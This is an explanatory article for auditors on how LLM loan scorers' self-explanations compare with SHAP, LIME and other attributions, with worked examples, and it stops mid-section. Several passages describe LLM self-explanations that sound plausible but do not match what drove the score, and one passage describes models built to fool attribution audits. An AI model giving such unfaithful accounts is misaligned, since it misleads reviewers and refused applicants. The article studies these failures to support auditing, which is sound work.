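# When a language model's stated reasons disagree with feature attributions, and what this means for auditors and compliance reviewers

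## Two ways to explain a language model's decision

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to a prompt. Researchers have begun to test LLMs as scorers, giving the model a record, such as a loan application, and having it return a rating. A user can also ask the model to explain the rating, and its answer is called a *self-explanation*. In *feature attribution*, an older approach, an analyst changes the inputs, records how the rating changes, and calculates a number for each input that estimates its effect on the rating. This approach does not use the model's self-explanation. The two approaches often identify different inputs as important, and whoever is responsible for the decision then has to determine whether the recorded reason is wrong.

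In an invented example, an applicant wants to borrow $12,000 over three years to pay for a wedding. She earns $58,000 a year and rents her home. Debt payments take 27% of her monthly income (her debt-to-income ratio), and she has used 92% of her credit card limit (her utilisation). From this record, the lender's LLM estimates a 0.40 probability that she will repay in full. The lender refuses anyone below 0.50, so it turns her down. A loan officer prompts the model for a reason, and the response gives her high debt-to-income ratio. A colleague then runs an attribution method on the same model and record. Card utilisation has the largest attribution, well above that of the debt-to-income ratio.

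The applicant is made up, but the ordering is realistic. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied the attribution method SHAP to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on a sample of 250 real loans. Utilisation had an importance of 0.044, compared with 0.019 for the debt-to-income ratio.

### How a language model comes to score a loan

Lenders build conventional credit models by fitting them to past loans whose outcomes are known, often with a method like LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. An LLM can make predictions without this step. AlMarri and colleagues took records from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, and wrote each one as 21 lines of text, each with a feature's name, a colon and its value. An instruction above the list told the LLM to predict whether the loan would end up "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off"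 (written off as a loss). Another below it asked for a probability between 0 and 1 and a brief explanation, both in a format that software can parse. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning that it contained no past loans as examples. Records can also be worded differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used templates that turn each row of a table into ordinary language.

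The applicant's 0.40 is therefore generated text. The model generates the digits by the same process as the words of its explanation, and there is no scoring formula behind them that a reviewer could read. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that the same record can yield different outputs on different runs because an LLM picks each next word partly at random. Researchers usually turn this randomness down as far as the software allows. Deleting a single comma from a prompt can also change the result, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026).

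### The forms a self-explanation takes

A request for "the reason" can produce quite different objects, depending on how the user words it. For the invented applicant, the same model might return any of these:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Free text | "The high debt-to-income ratio makes full repayment less likely." |
| Top factors | Debt-to-income ratio, interest rate, annual income |
| A score for each feature | Debt-to-income ratio −0.6; interest rate −0.3; annual income +0.1 |
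| Direction of effect | Debt-to-income ratio: negative |
| Counterfactual | "With a debt-to-income ratio of 18%, the prediction would have been repayment." |

Several of these forms come from research on text, where the features are words. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT judge movie reviews and score every word from −1 to 1, to three decimal places. They worried that this format might distort the answer because it is unnatural and people cannot produce such scores either, so they also tried asking for only the most important words. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, made the request stricter by asking for the words without which nobody could determine the text's sentiment. They also tested a variant in which the model blanks out those words itself.

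The forms differ in how precisely they predict the model's behaviour. "The high debt-to-income ratio makes full repayment less likely" is compatible with almost any behaviour, because it gives neither the size of the effect nor its rank among other factors. A counterfactual predicts that a specific change to the input will change the answer. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The user then asks it to edit the résumé by five words or fewer so that the answer would be reversed, and the model replaces "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". Anyone can test this by pasting the edited résumé into a new session, and in this example the answer did change. The new session is essential because a model with the earlier conversation still in its prompt may accept the candidate only because the user has just asked for an edit that would produce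 that answer.

It also matters whether the model gives its reasons before or after its answer. In what Huang and colleagues call explain-then-predict, the model writes its reasons first, so they become part of the text from which it generates the answer and can influence it. *Chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, works in this order. In predict-and-explain, the answer comes first. The loan officer's question to the LLM was of this kind. The model had already produced the 0.40 when it wrote the sentence about the debt-to-income ratio, so that sentence cannot have influenced the number and can at best describe its cause accurately. However, asking for reasons first may change the decision they are supposed to explain, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

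Prompts in the research on credit may concern one decision or a feature in general. For their general question, AlMarri and colleagues gave the model the name of a feature, without an applicant, and requested a one-word answer of positive, negative or neutral. The follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), used the same method, with and without a written rationale. An answer of "negative" for the debt-to-income ratio may be right across thousands of loans but fail to explain a particular applicant's score, which may have depended on something else. The question is also ambiguous. A prompt about the impact a feature "will have on the classification task" can elicit a fact about borrowers (people with heavy debts repay less often) as easily as a fact about the model. These general answers are therefore weaker evidence about a model's knowledge of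 its own workings than the studies' titles suggest.

### Explanations from outside

Feature attribution estimates how each input feature affects a model's output, without relying on the model's stated reasons. The simplest version, *occlusion*, removes one feature, runs the model again and records the change in the output. If the applicant's score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 when her card utilisation is removed, utilisation was lowering it. Removing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations, however. High utilisation might matter only for people on modest incomes, for example. *LIME* therefore repeatedly alters many features at once and fits a simple linear model to the results. *SHAP* estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

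All of these methods produce numbers for a single decision, and an analyst can combine the numbers from many decisions to describe the whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call explanations of a single decision *local* and explanations of the whole model *global*. A fair comparison must match a reason given for one decision with the attributions for that decision, and a general claim about a feature with that feature's attributions across many loans.

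When a model's self-explanation disagrees with a feature attribution, a reviewer needs further evidence to tell which one is wrong. AlMarri and colleagues describe SHAP as an audit baseline and self-explanations as "unverified rationales", which comes close to treating the attribution as the truth. There is some reason to trust attribution more, since it at least rests on what the model does when its inputs change. But attribution methods also have failings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several, including that the numbers may misrepresent the model's actual decision and that small changes in the data can alter them drastically.

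### Faithful and plausible

Much of the argument about explanations depends on the distinction between *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other.

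The sentence about the debt-to-income ratio is plausible. Any credit officer would accept it, since lenders have worried about that ratio for decades. But if the lender changes the ratio from 27% to 10%, leaves everything else the same, and the model still returns 0.40, the sentence looks unfaithful. Now suppose the score had depended on the purpose of the loan, and the model had answered, "The loan is for a wedding." A credit officer would find this odd, perhaps alarming, but it would be faithful. It would also be far more useful to anyone checking the model, because it would reveal a fault they could miss if the model cited the debt-to-income ratio instead.

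Neither property depends on whether the prediction was right. A model can misjudge an applicant and still give a faithful account of how it did so. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing from them about how the system reached its answers. So when experienced underwriters approve of a model's reasons, the lender learns only that the reasons sound plausible to the underwriters.

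LLMs are especially good at sounding plausible. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to the breadth of human writing in the training data and to later training on human feedback. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that plausibility also varies with the reader. A layperson may find technical vocabulary persuasive where a specialist sees a mistake. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluency makes an ungrounded rationale dangerous in credit decisions, because it can persuade better than the correct one.

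Researchers disagree about whether an LLM can explain its own decisions faithfully. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it, because the model generates its explanation in the same way as its prediction and has no access to information about how it reached that prediction. Madsen and colleagues think it may be possible, because the same trained network produces both outputs, so the explanation could in principle draw on, or simulate, whatever drives the decision. They add that self-knowledge may not be necessary. If a model imitates human judgement well both when it decides and when it explains, the explanation will match the decision. Such a match looks unreliable for a lender, because it fails when the model's scoring departs from what a textbook underwriter would do, which is when a reviewer most needs an accurate explanation. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found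 something close to this in three text-classification tasks. Self-explanations that picked out parts of the input largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decisions, and the results suggested that these explanations were guesses drawn from training data.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always mislead for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases. If both utilisation and the debt-to-income ratio lowered the applicant's score, a sentence that mentions only the ratio is incomplete. How serious the omission is depends on how much of the reduction came from utilisation.

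### Three comparisons that look alike

Studies of LLMs in credit set several kinds of explanation side by side, and their headline findings are easy to mix up.

For the refused applicant, the relevant comparison is between the LLM's stated reasons and feature attributions computed on the same LLM for the same decision. If they disagree, the LLM's explanation of its decision may be wrong.

Researchers also compare an LLM's attributions with those of a conventional model on the same data, without prompting the LLM for reasons. In the LendingClub results, utilisation had an importance of 0.018 for LightGBM and 0.044 for Gemma, while the debt-to-income ratio had an importance of 0.019 for both. The models evidently weigh the same record differently, which is useful for a lender to know before replacing one with the other. However, Gemma could differ from LightGBM on every feature and still describe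 its own behaviour with perfect accuracy.

In a third arrangement, the LLM only explains another model's decision. A conventional model scores the loan, an attribution method calculates the feature attributions, and the LLM turns them into prose. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, call this role the translator. A translator's characteristic error is to misstate the attributions it is given. They also tested a variant in which the LLM had to infer which features mattered to the credit model without seeing the attributions. Its rankings generally matched the credit model's poorly. Someone could easily mistake this variant for self-explanation, but the LLM was guessing about another model, so the result leaves open how well an LLM describes its own decisions.

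### Who reads the explanation

Different readers at a regulated lender need different things from the same explanation. The credit analyst handling the application needs a local reason quickly, to decide whether to override the score. The *model validator*, who independently checks whether a model works as claimed, cares more about the pattern over many applications. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US banking agencies, encourages "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. Internal auditors assess whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, generally without repeating the validator's tests. The guidance does not cover generative AI, so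 a bank that scores loans with an LLM has to decide for itself how far to apply these roles.

Compliance officers look for explanations they can file and defend. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) groups them with regulators as readers who require traceable documentation and measures of fairness. Examiners from supervisory agencies come in later, from outside the firm, and usually want more technical detail than customers do.

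The customer has the least information and the most at stake. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit a layperson best, for example that the lender would have approved a mortgage if the borrower's average debt had been 15% lower. Such a statement encourages the applicant to act. In many places, the law also entitles refused applicants to some statement of reasons. If the lender passes on the LLM's sentence about the debt-to-income ratio, the applicant may spend a year paying off her car loan while her cards stay near their limit. If the attribution is right, her score will have barely moved when she applies again.

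## How attribution scores are computed, and what they can prove

A small example is enough to work through the main attribution methods by hand. Suppose the lender's model uses only three features of the refused applicant: her debt-to-income ratio (D), income (I) and card utilisation (U). An analyst runs it on every combination and gets the probabilities of repayment below. The applicant and the numbers are fictional, and these numbers replace the single figure used earlier to illustrate occlusion.

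| Features in the record | Predicted probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 |
| I | 0.75 |
| U | 0.50 |
| D and I | 0.70 |
| D and U | 0.40 |
| I and U | 0.55 |
| D, I and U | 0.40 |

The model returns 0.70 without any of her details and 0.40 with all of them. Attribution methods differ in how much of this 0.30 drop they assign to each feature.

### Shapley values, worked by hand

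In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses this rule to divide a model's prediction among its features.

The analyst adds the features to an empty record one at a time and notes how far each one moves the score. The result depends on the order. If utilisation comes first, the score drops from 0.70 to 0.50, but if it comes last, the score drops from 0.70 to 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, and three features have six:

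| Order | Change from D | Change from I | Change from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, I, U | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| D, U, I | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| I, D, U | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| I, U, D | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| U, D, I | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| U, I, D | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| **Average** | **−0.108** | **+0.042** | **−0.233** |

As a formula, the Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

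Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when the record contains only the features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the debt-to-income ratio, the sum is ⅓ × (−0.10) for the orders where it comes first, plus ⅙ × (−0.05) for the order where it follows only income, ⅙ × (−0.10) for the order where it follows only utilisation, and ⅓ × (−0.15) for the orders where it comes last. The total is −0.108, as in the table.

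The three values add up to exactly −0.30. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*, and it is one of three conditions in their case for Shapley values. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the record gets zero. *Consistency* requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their theorem is that only Shapley values meet all three conditions among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), corrects parts of their argument and proves uniqueness under slightly different conditions.

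The theorem specifies how to average the numbers in the first table, but not how to obtain them. The analyst still has to decide what it means for the model to lack a feature, and most of the difficulties with attribution start with that decision.

### Occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full record, so it uses only four of the eight probabilities. It gives −0.15 for the debt-to-income ratio, 0 for income and −0.30 for utilisation. These add up to −0.45, more than the whole fall, because occlusion counts an effect twice if it depends on two features together. Removing either feature removes the whole effect, so it is included in both scores.

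The two methods differ on income, which has a Shapley value of +0.042 and an occlusion score of zero. Both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures only the effect of removing income from the complete record, which does not change the score. The Shapley value averages that effect with the effects of adding income to less complete records, which always raises the score.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random features from many copies of the record and fits a linear equation to the model's outputs, with more weight on the copies that resemble the original. The equation has a limited number of terms, and its coefficients are the attributions. Three features allow only eight different copies. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are −0.10 for the debt-to-income ratio, +0.05 for income and −0.225 for utilisation.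 These are close to the Shapley values, but the equation returns 0.44 for the full record instead of the model's 0.40, so it lacks local accuracy.

Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that makes such a fit return exact Shapley values, and named the method Kernel SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen their weights by judgement. They warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the record, there may be no linear equation that describes it faithfully, and they suggest telling the user how well the equation fits.

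*Integrated gradients* requires access to the inside of a neural network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input that stands for an absence of information, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input. Along the way they compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The attribution of input i is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

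IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In this formula, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the network's output. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral to within 5%.

These attributions also add up to the change in the output, but they can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise in the output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line between the starting and final values. Shapley values assign one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms.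 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and supplies four sets of conditions that do single out the method.

Such differences also occur outside toy cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

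### What changes when the model is an LLM

The analyst must first choose which output to attribute. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues used the probability stated in the model's written answer. A lender would act on this number, but it can be coarse. If the model tends to write round figures, a feature that shifts its prediction only slightly may not change the written number and so get an attribution of zero.

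An alternative is the log-probability of a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Before generating each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate. The analyst can record the logarithm of the probability of "Paid", for example, which responds to small changes that would not show in the written figure. However, the software has to expose these probabilities, and they may not match the figure that the lender used. The units also differ, since a fall in probability from 0.70 to 0.40 is a fall of 0.30 in probability but 0.56 in its natural logarithm. Integrated gradients needs a continuous output like this one, because text has no gradient.

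*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) attributes a third quantity, the similarity in meaning between the answer to a shortened prompt and the answer to the full one. This suits open-ended answers, such as a suggested diagnosis. For a loan decision, it would show that a feature mattered but not whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

There are also several ways to remove a feature from a prompt. Naudot and colleagues delete it. On a loan application, though, a missing income line may itself lower the applicant's score, and the change would then reflect the omission instead of her income. AlMarri and colleagues keep the feature but replace its value with values from background data. They reduce each dataset to five representative records using *k-means clustering*, which groups similar records and takes the centre of each group.

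Deleting words from running text breaks the grammar. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad", on which a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may behave unpredictably. Its method uses a second LLM to fill the gaps with fluent wording, leaving the other words unchanged, and creates 20 such versions of each text. The paper tests this on 150 texts with classifiers built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The method beat LIME on all three datasets, and on movie reviews it scored 0.681 against 0.665 for integrated gradients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the score measured agreement with the words that human annotators had marked as important, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The test therefore does not show whether fluent replacements make attributions more faithful.

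Random output can also prevent Shapley attributions from adding up to the change in the score. In a Shapley calculation, each intermediate record is the end of one step and the start of the next, so its score cancels out of the total only if the model returns the same score both times. For example, if the record with the debt-to-income ratio alone gets 0.60 on one run and 0.65 on the next, the three changes in the order D, I, U are −0.10, +0.05 and −0.30. These add up to −0.35, although the score fell by only 0.30.

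Naudot and colleagues prove that local accuracy is not guaranteed under these conditions. Storing the first answer for each record and reusing it restores the guarantee, though they warn that this can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but does not restore the guarantee. The noise affects small attributions most. Even a feature with no effect would rarely score exactly zero, so an analyst should find out how much the score varies between identical runs before interpreting the +0.042 for income.

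### What an estimate costs

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features. Three features have eight subsets, but the 21 features in the loan records have about 2.1 million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that it has no known efficient general method.

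AlMarri and colleagues therefore estimated the values from a sample of orders. The software starts with a record of background values and switches in the applicant's real values one at a time, which takes 22 evaluations for 21 features. It runs each evaluation with all five background records and goes through four random orders, so one loan takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the LLM, and the sample of 250 takes about 110,000. They estimate that Kernel SHAP would take 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls per loan, about five times as many.

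The count of 440 may be too low. According to the SHAP library's documentation, this estimator runs through each order forwards and then backwards, which would bring the total closer to 840 calls per loan.

Four orders are a very small sample when 21 features have about 5 × 10¹⁹. An analyst cannot detect a poor estimate by checking the total, because the values add up exactly however few runs the estimator makes, according to the SHAP tutorial *Permutation explainer*. Suppose the analyst uses only the order D, I, U and its reverse for the invented applicant. The estimates are −0.125 for the debt-to-income ratio, +0.075 for income and −0.25 for utilisation. They add up to −0.30, as they should, but the figure for income is nearly double its true value. One forward and backward run gives exact values only if no interaction involves more than two features, and here all three interact.

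Naudot and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer model calls than full Shapley values. They compute Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features, keeping everything outside the window in the prompt, then slide the window along by one. With a window of three, 21 features would need about 150 calls. A window of one is the same as occlusion, and a window that covers all the features gives full Shapley values. They had GPT-4.1 mini suggest a diagnosis from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. Measured against the full calculation, a window of three was steadier than occlusion but less steady than full Shapley values with stored answers. However, the scores depend on which features are next to each other in the prompt. In one constructed example, two features with identical roles get scores of ½ and ¼.

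### Background data and correlated features

The choice of background data can reverse the sign of an attribution. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose such a model's score falls by 0.004 for each percentage point of card utilisation, and an applicant's utilisation is 92%. If the background is the lender's whole portfolio, which averages 50%, the SHAP value is −0.004 × 42 = −0.168. If the background is previously refused applicants, who average 95%, it is +0.012. The same utilisation therefore counts heavily against the applicant in one report and slightly in her favour in another. Both values are correct for their backgrounds, but a reader can't interpret them properly unless the report states which background it used.

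*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SHAP as estimating how a prediction changes because a feature differs from its average. The sign of a SHAP value therefore does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. If higher income raises a model's prediction, a negative SHAP value for income may mean only that the applicant earns less than the average borrower.

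Correlated features require a further choice about how to compute attributions. For example, half of a lender's applicants might have high utilisation and a high card balance, while the other half have low values of both. The lender's model uses only utilisation and returns 0.40 when it is high and 0.80 when it is low, so the average output is 0.60. For an applicant with high values, the attributions must account for an output 0.20 below that average.

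In an *interventional* calculation, the analyst replaces a missing feature with values from other applicants, regardless of the rest of the record. Changing the balance never affects the score, so utilisation gets −0.20 and the balance gets 0. In a *conditional* calculation, the analyst uses only values that occur together with the rest of the record. A high balance always goes with high utilisation, so knowing the balance alone lowers the expected score to 0.40. Each feature therefore gets −0.10, even though the model never uses the balance.

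Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional and interventional versions agree only when the features are independent of one another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model used a feature should prefer that version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional form but assume independence to simplify the estimation. Kernel SHAP uses the interventional version by default.

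That choice can create unrealistic inputs. The applicant wants $12,000 over three years. If the analyst replaces her monthly instalment with another borrower's $95, the 36 payments come to only $3,420, far less than the loan. A conventional model that treats the amount and the instalment separately would score this record like any other. An LLM's output might change because the two figures are inconsistent, and the analyst would then wrongly attribute the change to the instalment itself. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2017, when they speculated that mixtures of real and baseline inputs could produce artefacts because they look nothing like the training data.

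### An impossibility theorem

A refused applicant may want to know whether lowering her utilisation would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, answer such a question better than guessing. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

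In a model with only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the score minus the average score, which does not measure the model's slope at the applicant's own value. Two such models could both return 0.40 at 92% utilisation, but as utilisation falls to 85%, one model's score rises and the other's drops. Their scores at distant values, such as 30%, can still give them the same average and therefore the same SHAP value. An analyst who sees only the SHAP value cannot tell which model would raise the applicant's score if she paid down her cards.

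Bilodeau and colleagues show that a construction of this kind works for any applicant, any feature and any two local behaviours. It requires that some of the background data lie outside the range in question, and that the type of model be flexible enough to bend in this way, as moderately large neural networks are. They state the result in terms of a test that tries to detect some behaviour from the attribution alone. *Sensitivity* is how often the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* is how often it correctly reports its absence, each for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is that

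specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a test that ignores the model and tosses a coin does equally well. Two common ways of reading attributions therefore fail. A positive value does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a value of zero does not imply that the score is insensitive to the feature.

They also ran experiments with neural networks trained on five tables of data (one on credit approvals) and three sets of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, though not reliably.

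The theorem covers the worst case among all models of a flexible type, and a particular model may be much simpler. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that methods such as SHAP recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and they suspect that simplicity explains the better results on tabular data. But an analyst cannot determine from SHAP values alone whether a model is nearly linear, and there is little reason to assume this of an LLM that scores loans.

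They recommend defining the question and then testing the model directly. Here, the analyst would rerun the applicant's record with utilisation at 85%, 75% and 60% and read off the scores. Removal tests, which delete the features an explanation names, also test the model directly. A systematic search takes more evaluations. They calculate that an analyst would need roughly 20,000 to find out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features and to catch over 90% of the cases where it does. That figure assumes that a small change in the input never causes a large jump in the output, which may not be true of LLMs, since deleting a comma can change their answers.

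### Manipulation, and a dispute about importance

A developer can also mislead attribution methods on purpose. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to build a discriminatory model so that SHAP and LIME attribute its decisions to harmless features. Both methods rely on how the model responds to artificial records, which may differ from how it treats real applicants. Sarpong and Commey cite other work in which attributions changed almost arbitrarily while the predictions stayed nearly the same. A clean SHAP report is therefore weak evidence when the model's supplier has an interest in the result and knows how the bank will test it. These findings are not a reason to suspect concealment in an ordinary LLM.

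Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are calculated exactly and honestly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and later papers, they define importance logically, using sets of facts that guarantee a decision whatever else the record contains. Each set must be minimal, meaning that it would no longer guarantee the decision if any fact were removed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

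Suppose a lender approves everyone with low utilisation, but approves people with high utilisation only if they have a guarantor. An applicant with low utilisation and no guarantor is approved on utilisation alone, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0, and all four types of applicant are equally common, the Shapley values are +0.375 for utilisation and −0.125 for the missing guarantor. The −0.125 comes from the order in which the guarantor is considered first. Before utilisation is known, learning that there is no guarantor lowers the chance of approval from 0.75 to 0.50, and this drop of 0.25 is averaged with the zero change in the other order.

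Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) works through a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

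Much of this dispute is about what "important" should mean. In the example, the lack of a guarantor does lower the chance of approval for someone whose utilisation is unknown, and Shapley values average over such cases by design. Sarpong and Commey defend attribution methods in this way. They argue that when two methods differ, asking which is correct is usually "ill-posed" because each rests on its own assumptions.

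*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the narrower objection that other definitions of the Shapley value exist, and responds that it uses the well-established one. The critics have since worked on repairs too. Marques-Silva co-wrote *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, which is cited in *The Explanation Game* (2025).

The logical definition appeals to someone who has been refused because she wants to know which facts were enough to refuse her. But it is hard to apply to an LLM, because proving that a set of facts guarantees a refusal would mean checking every possible version of the rest of the record. Averages over a sample of records are easier to obtain, but they should not be presented as guarantees.

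### Evidence about behaviour

Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to satisfy *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks that return the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. SHAP also satisfies this when the analyst uses the same removal rule and background data for both models, since it uses only inputs and outputs. An attribution therefore cannot be a record of the model's reasoning. One model might calculate the applicant's monthly debt payments and compare them with a limit, while another might match her to similar cases in its training data. The two models would still have the same SHAP values if they returned the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

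Attributions are not evidence about borrowers either, so a lender cannot use SHAP values to justify a claim that high utilisation leads to default. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, and 42% of them used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. In simulations with simple linear relationships and accurate models, the attributions typically did not match the true effects and sometimes had the wrong sign. The match was worse when features were correlated.

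An attribution can show that removing utilisation by a stated rule, against stated background data, changes the model's score by a certain amount on average. That is enough to challenge the reason the loan officer received. Utilisation lowered the applicant's score about twice as much as her debt-to-income ratio did, whether the analyst uses Shapley values (−0.233 against −0.108), occlusion (−0.30 against −0.15) or the equally weighted linear fit (−0.225 against −0.10). The ratio did count against her, so the model's stated reason is incomplete rather than false. If the model had instead said that her income played no part, the reviewer could not tell from these numbers whether that was true, because occlusion supports that answer but the Shapley value contradicts it.

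## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

A reviewer who checks more than a handful of loans needs to measure numerically how far the model's stated reasons differ from the attributions. Several measures are in use, and reviewers who use different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of explanations. The example below shows how this happens by adding two features to the refused applicant's record, the interest rate and the term of the loan. The attributions are invented and again add up to the 0.30 fall in her score. The stated scores are the model's answer when a user asks it to rate each feature from −1 to 1. Both rankings use absolute values.

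| Feature | Attribution | Rank | Stated score | Stated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −0.18 | 1 | −0.4 | 3 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.09 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Interest rate | −0.05 | 3 | −0.3 | 4 |
| Income | +0.03 | 4 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Loan term | −0.01 | 5 | −0.1 | 5 |

### Directions, top factors and whole rankings

*Direction agreement* is the share of features that push the score the same way in both explanations. Here it is five out of five, so an auditor who used only this measure could report that the explanations are fully consistent. If the auditor instead compared only the first factor, they would report that the stated reason is wrong, because the model named the debt-to-income ratio but utilisation has the largest attribution.

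For a single applicant, the direction of a feature's effect is the sign of its attribution. A general claim, such as "this feature has a negative impact", needs a different test. AlMarri and colleagues calculate the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values across the sample. They label the feature positive if the correlation is above 0.1, negative if it is below −0.1, and neutral in between. This works for a steady trend, but a feature that lowers the score at both very low and very high values could be labeled neutral despite its large effect.

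*Top-k overlap* compares the k most important features in each explanation:

overlap = |Aₖ ∩ Bₖ| / k

Aₖ and Bₖ are the two sets of top features, and the numerator counts the features they share. The top two are utilisation and the debt ratio in one explanation, and the debt ratio and income in the other, so the overlap is ½. The overlap is 0 for k = 1, ⅔ for k = 3 and 1 for k = 4, so anyone who chooses k after seeing the results can largely choose how much agreement to report. Some studies instead use *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, and gives ⅓ for the top two.

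*Spearman's rank correlation* covers the whole order:

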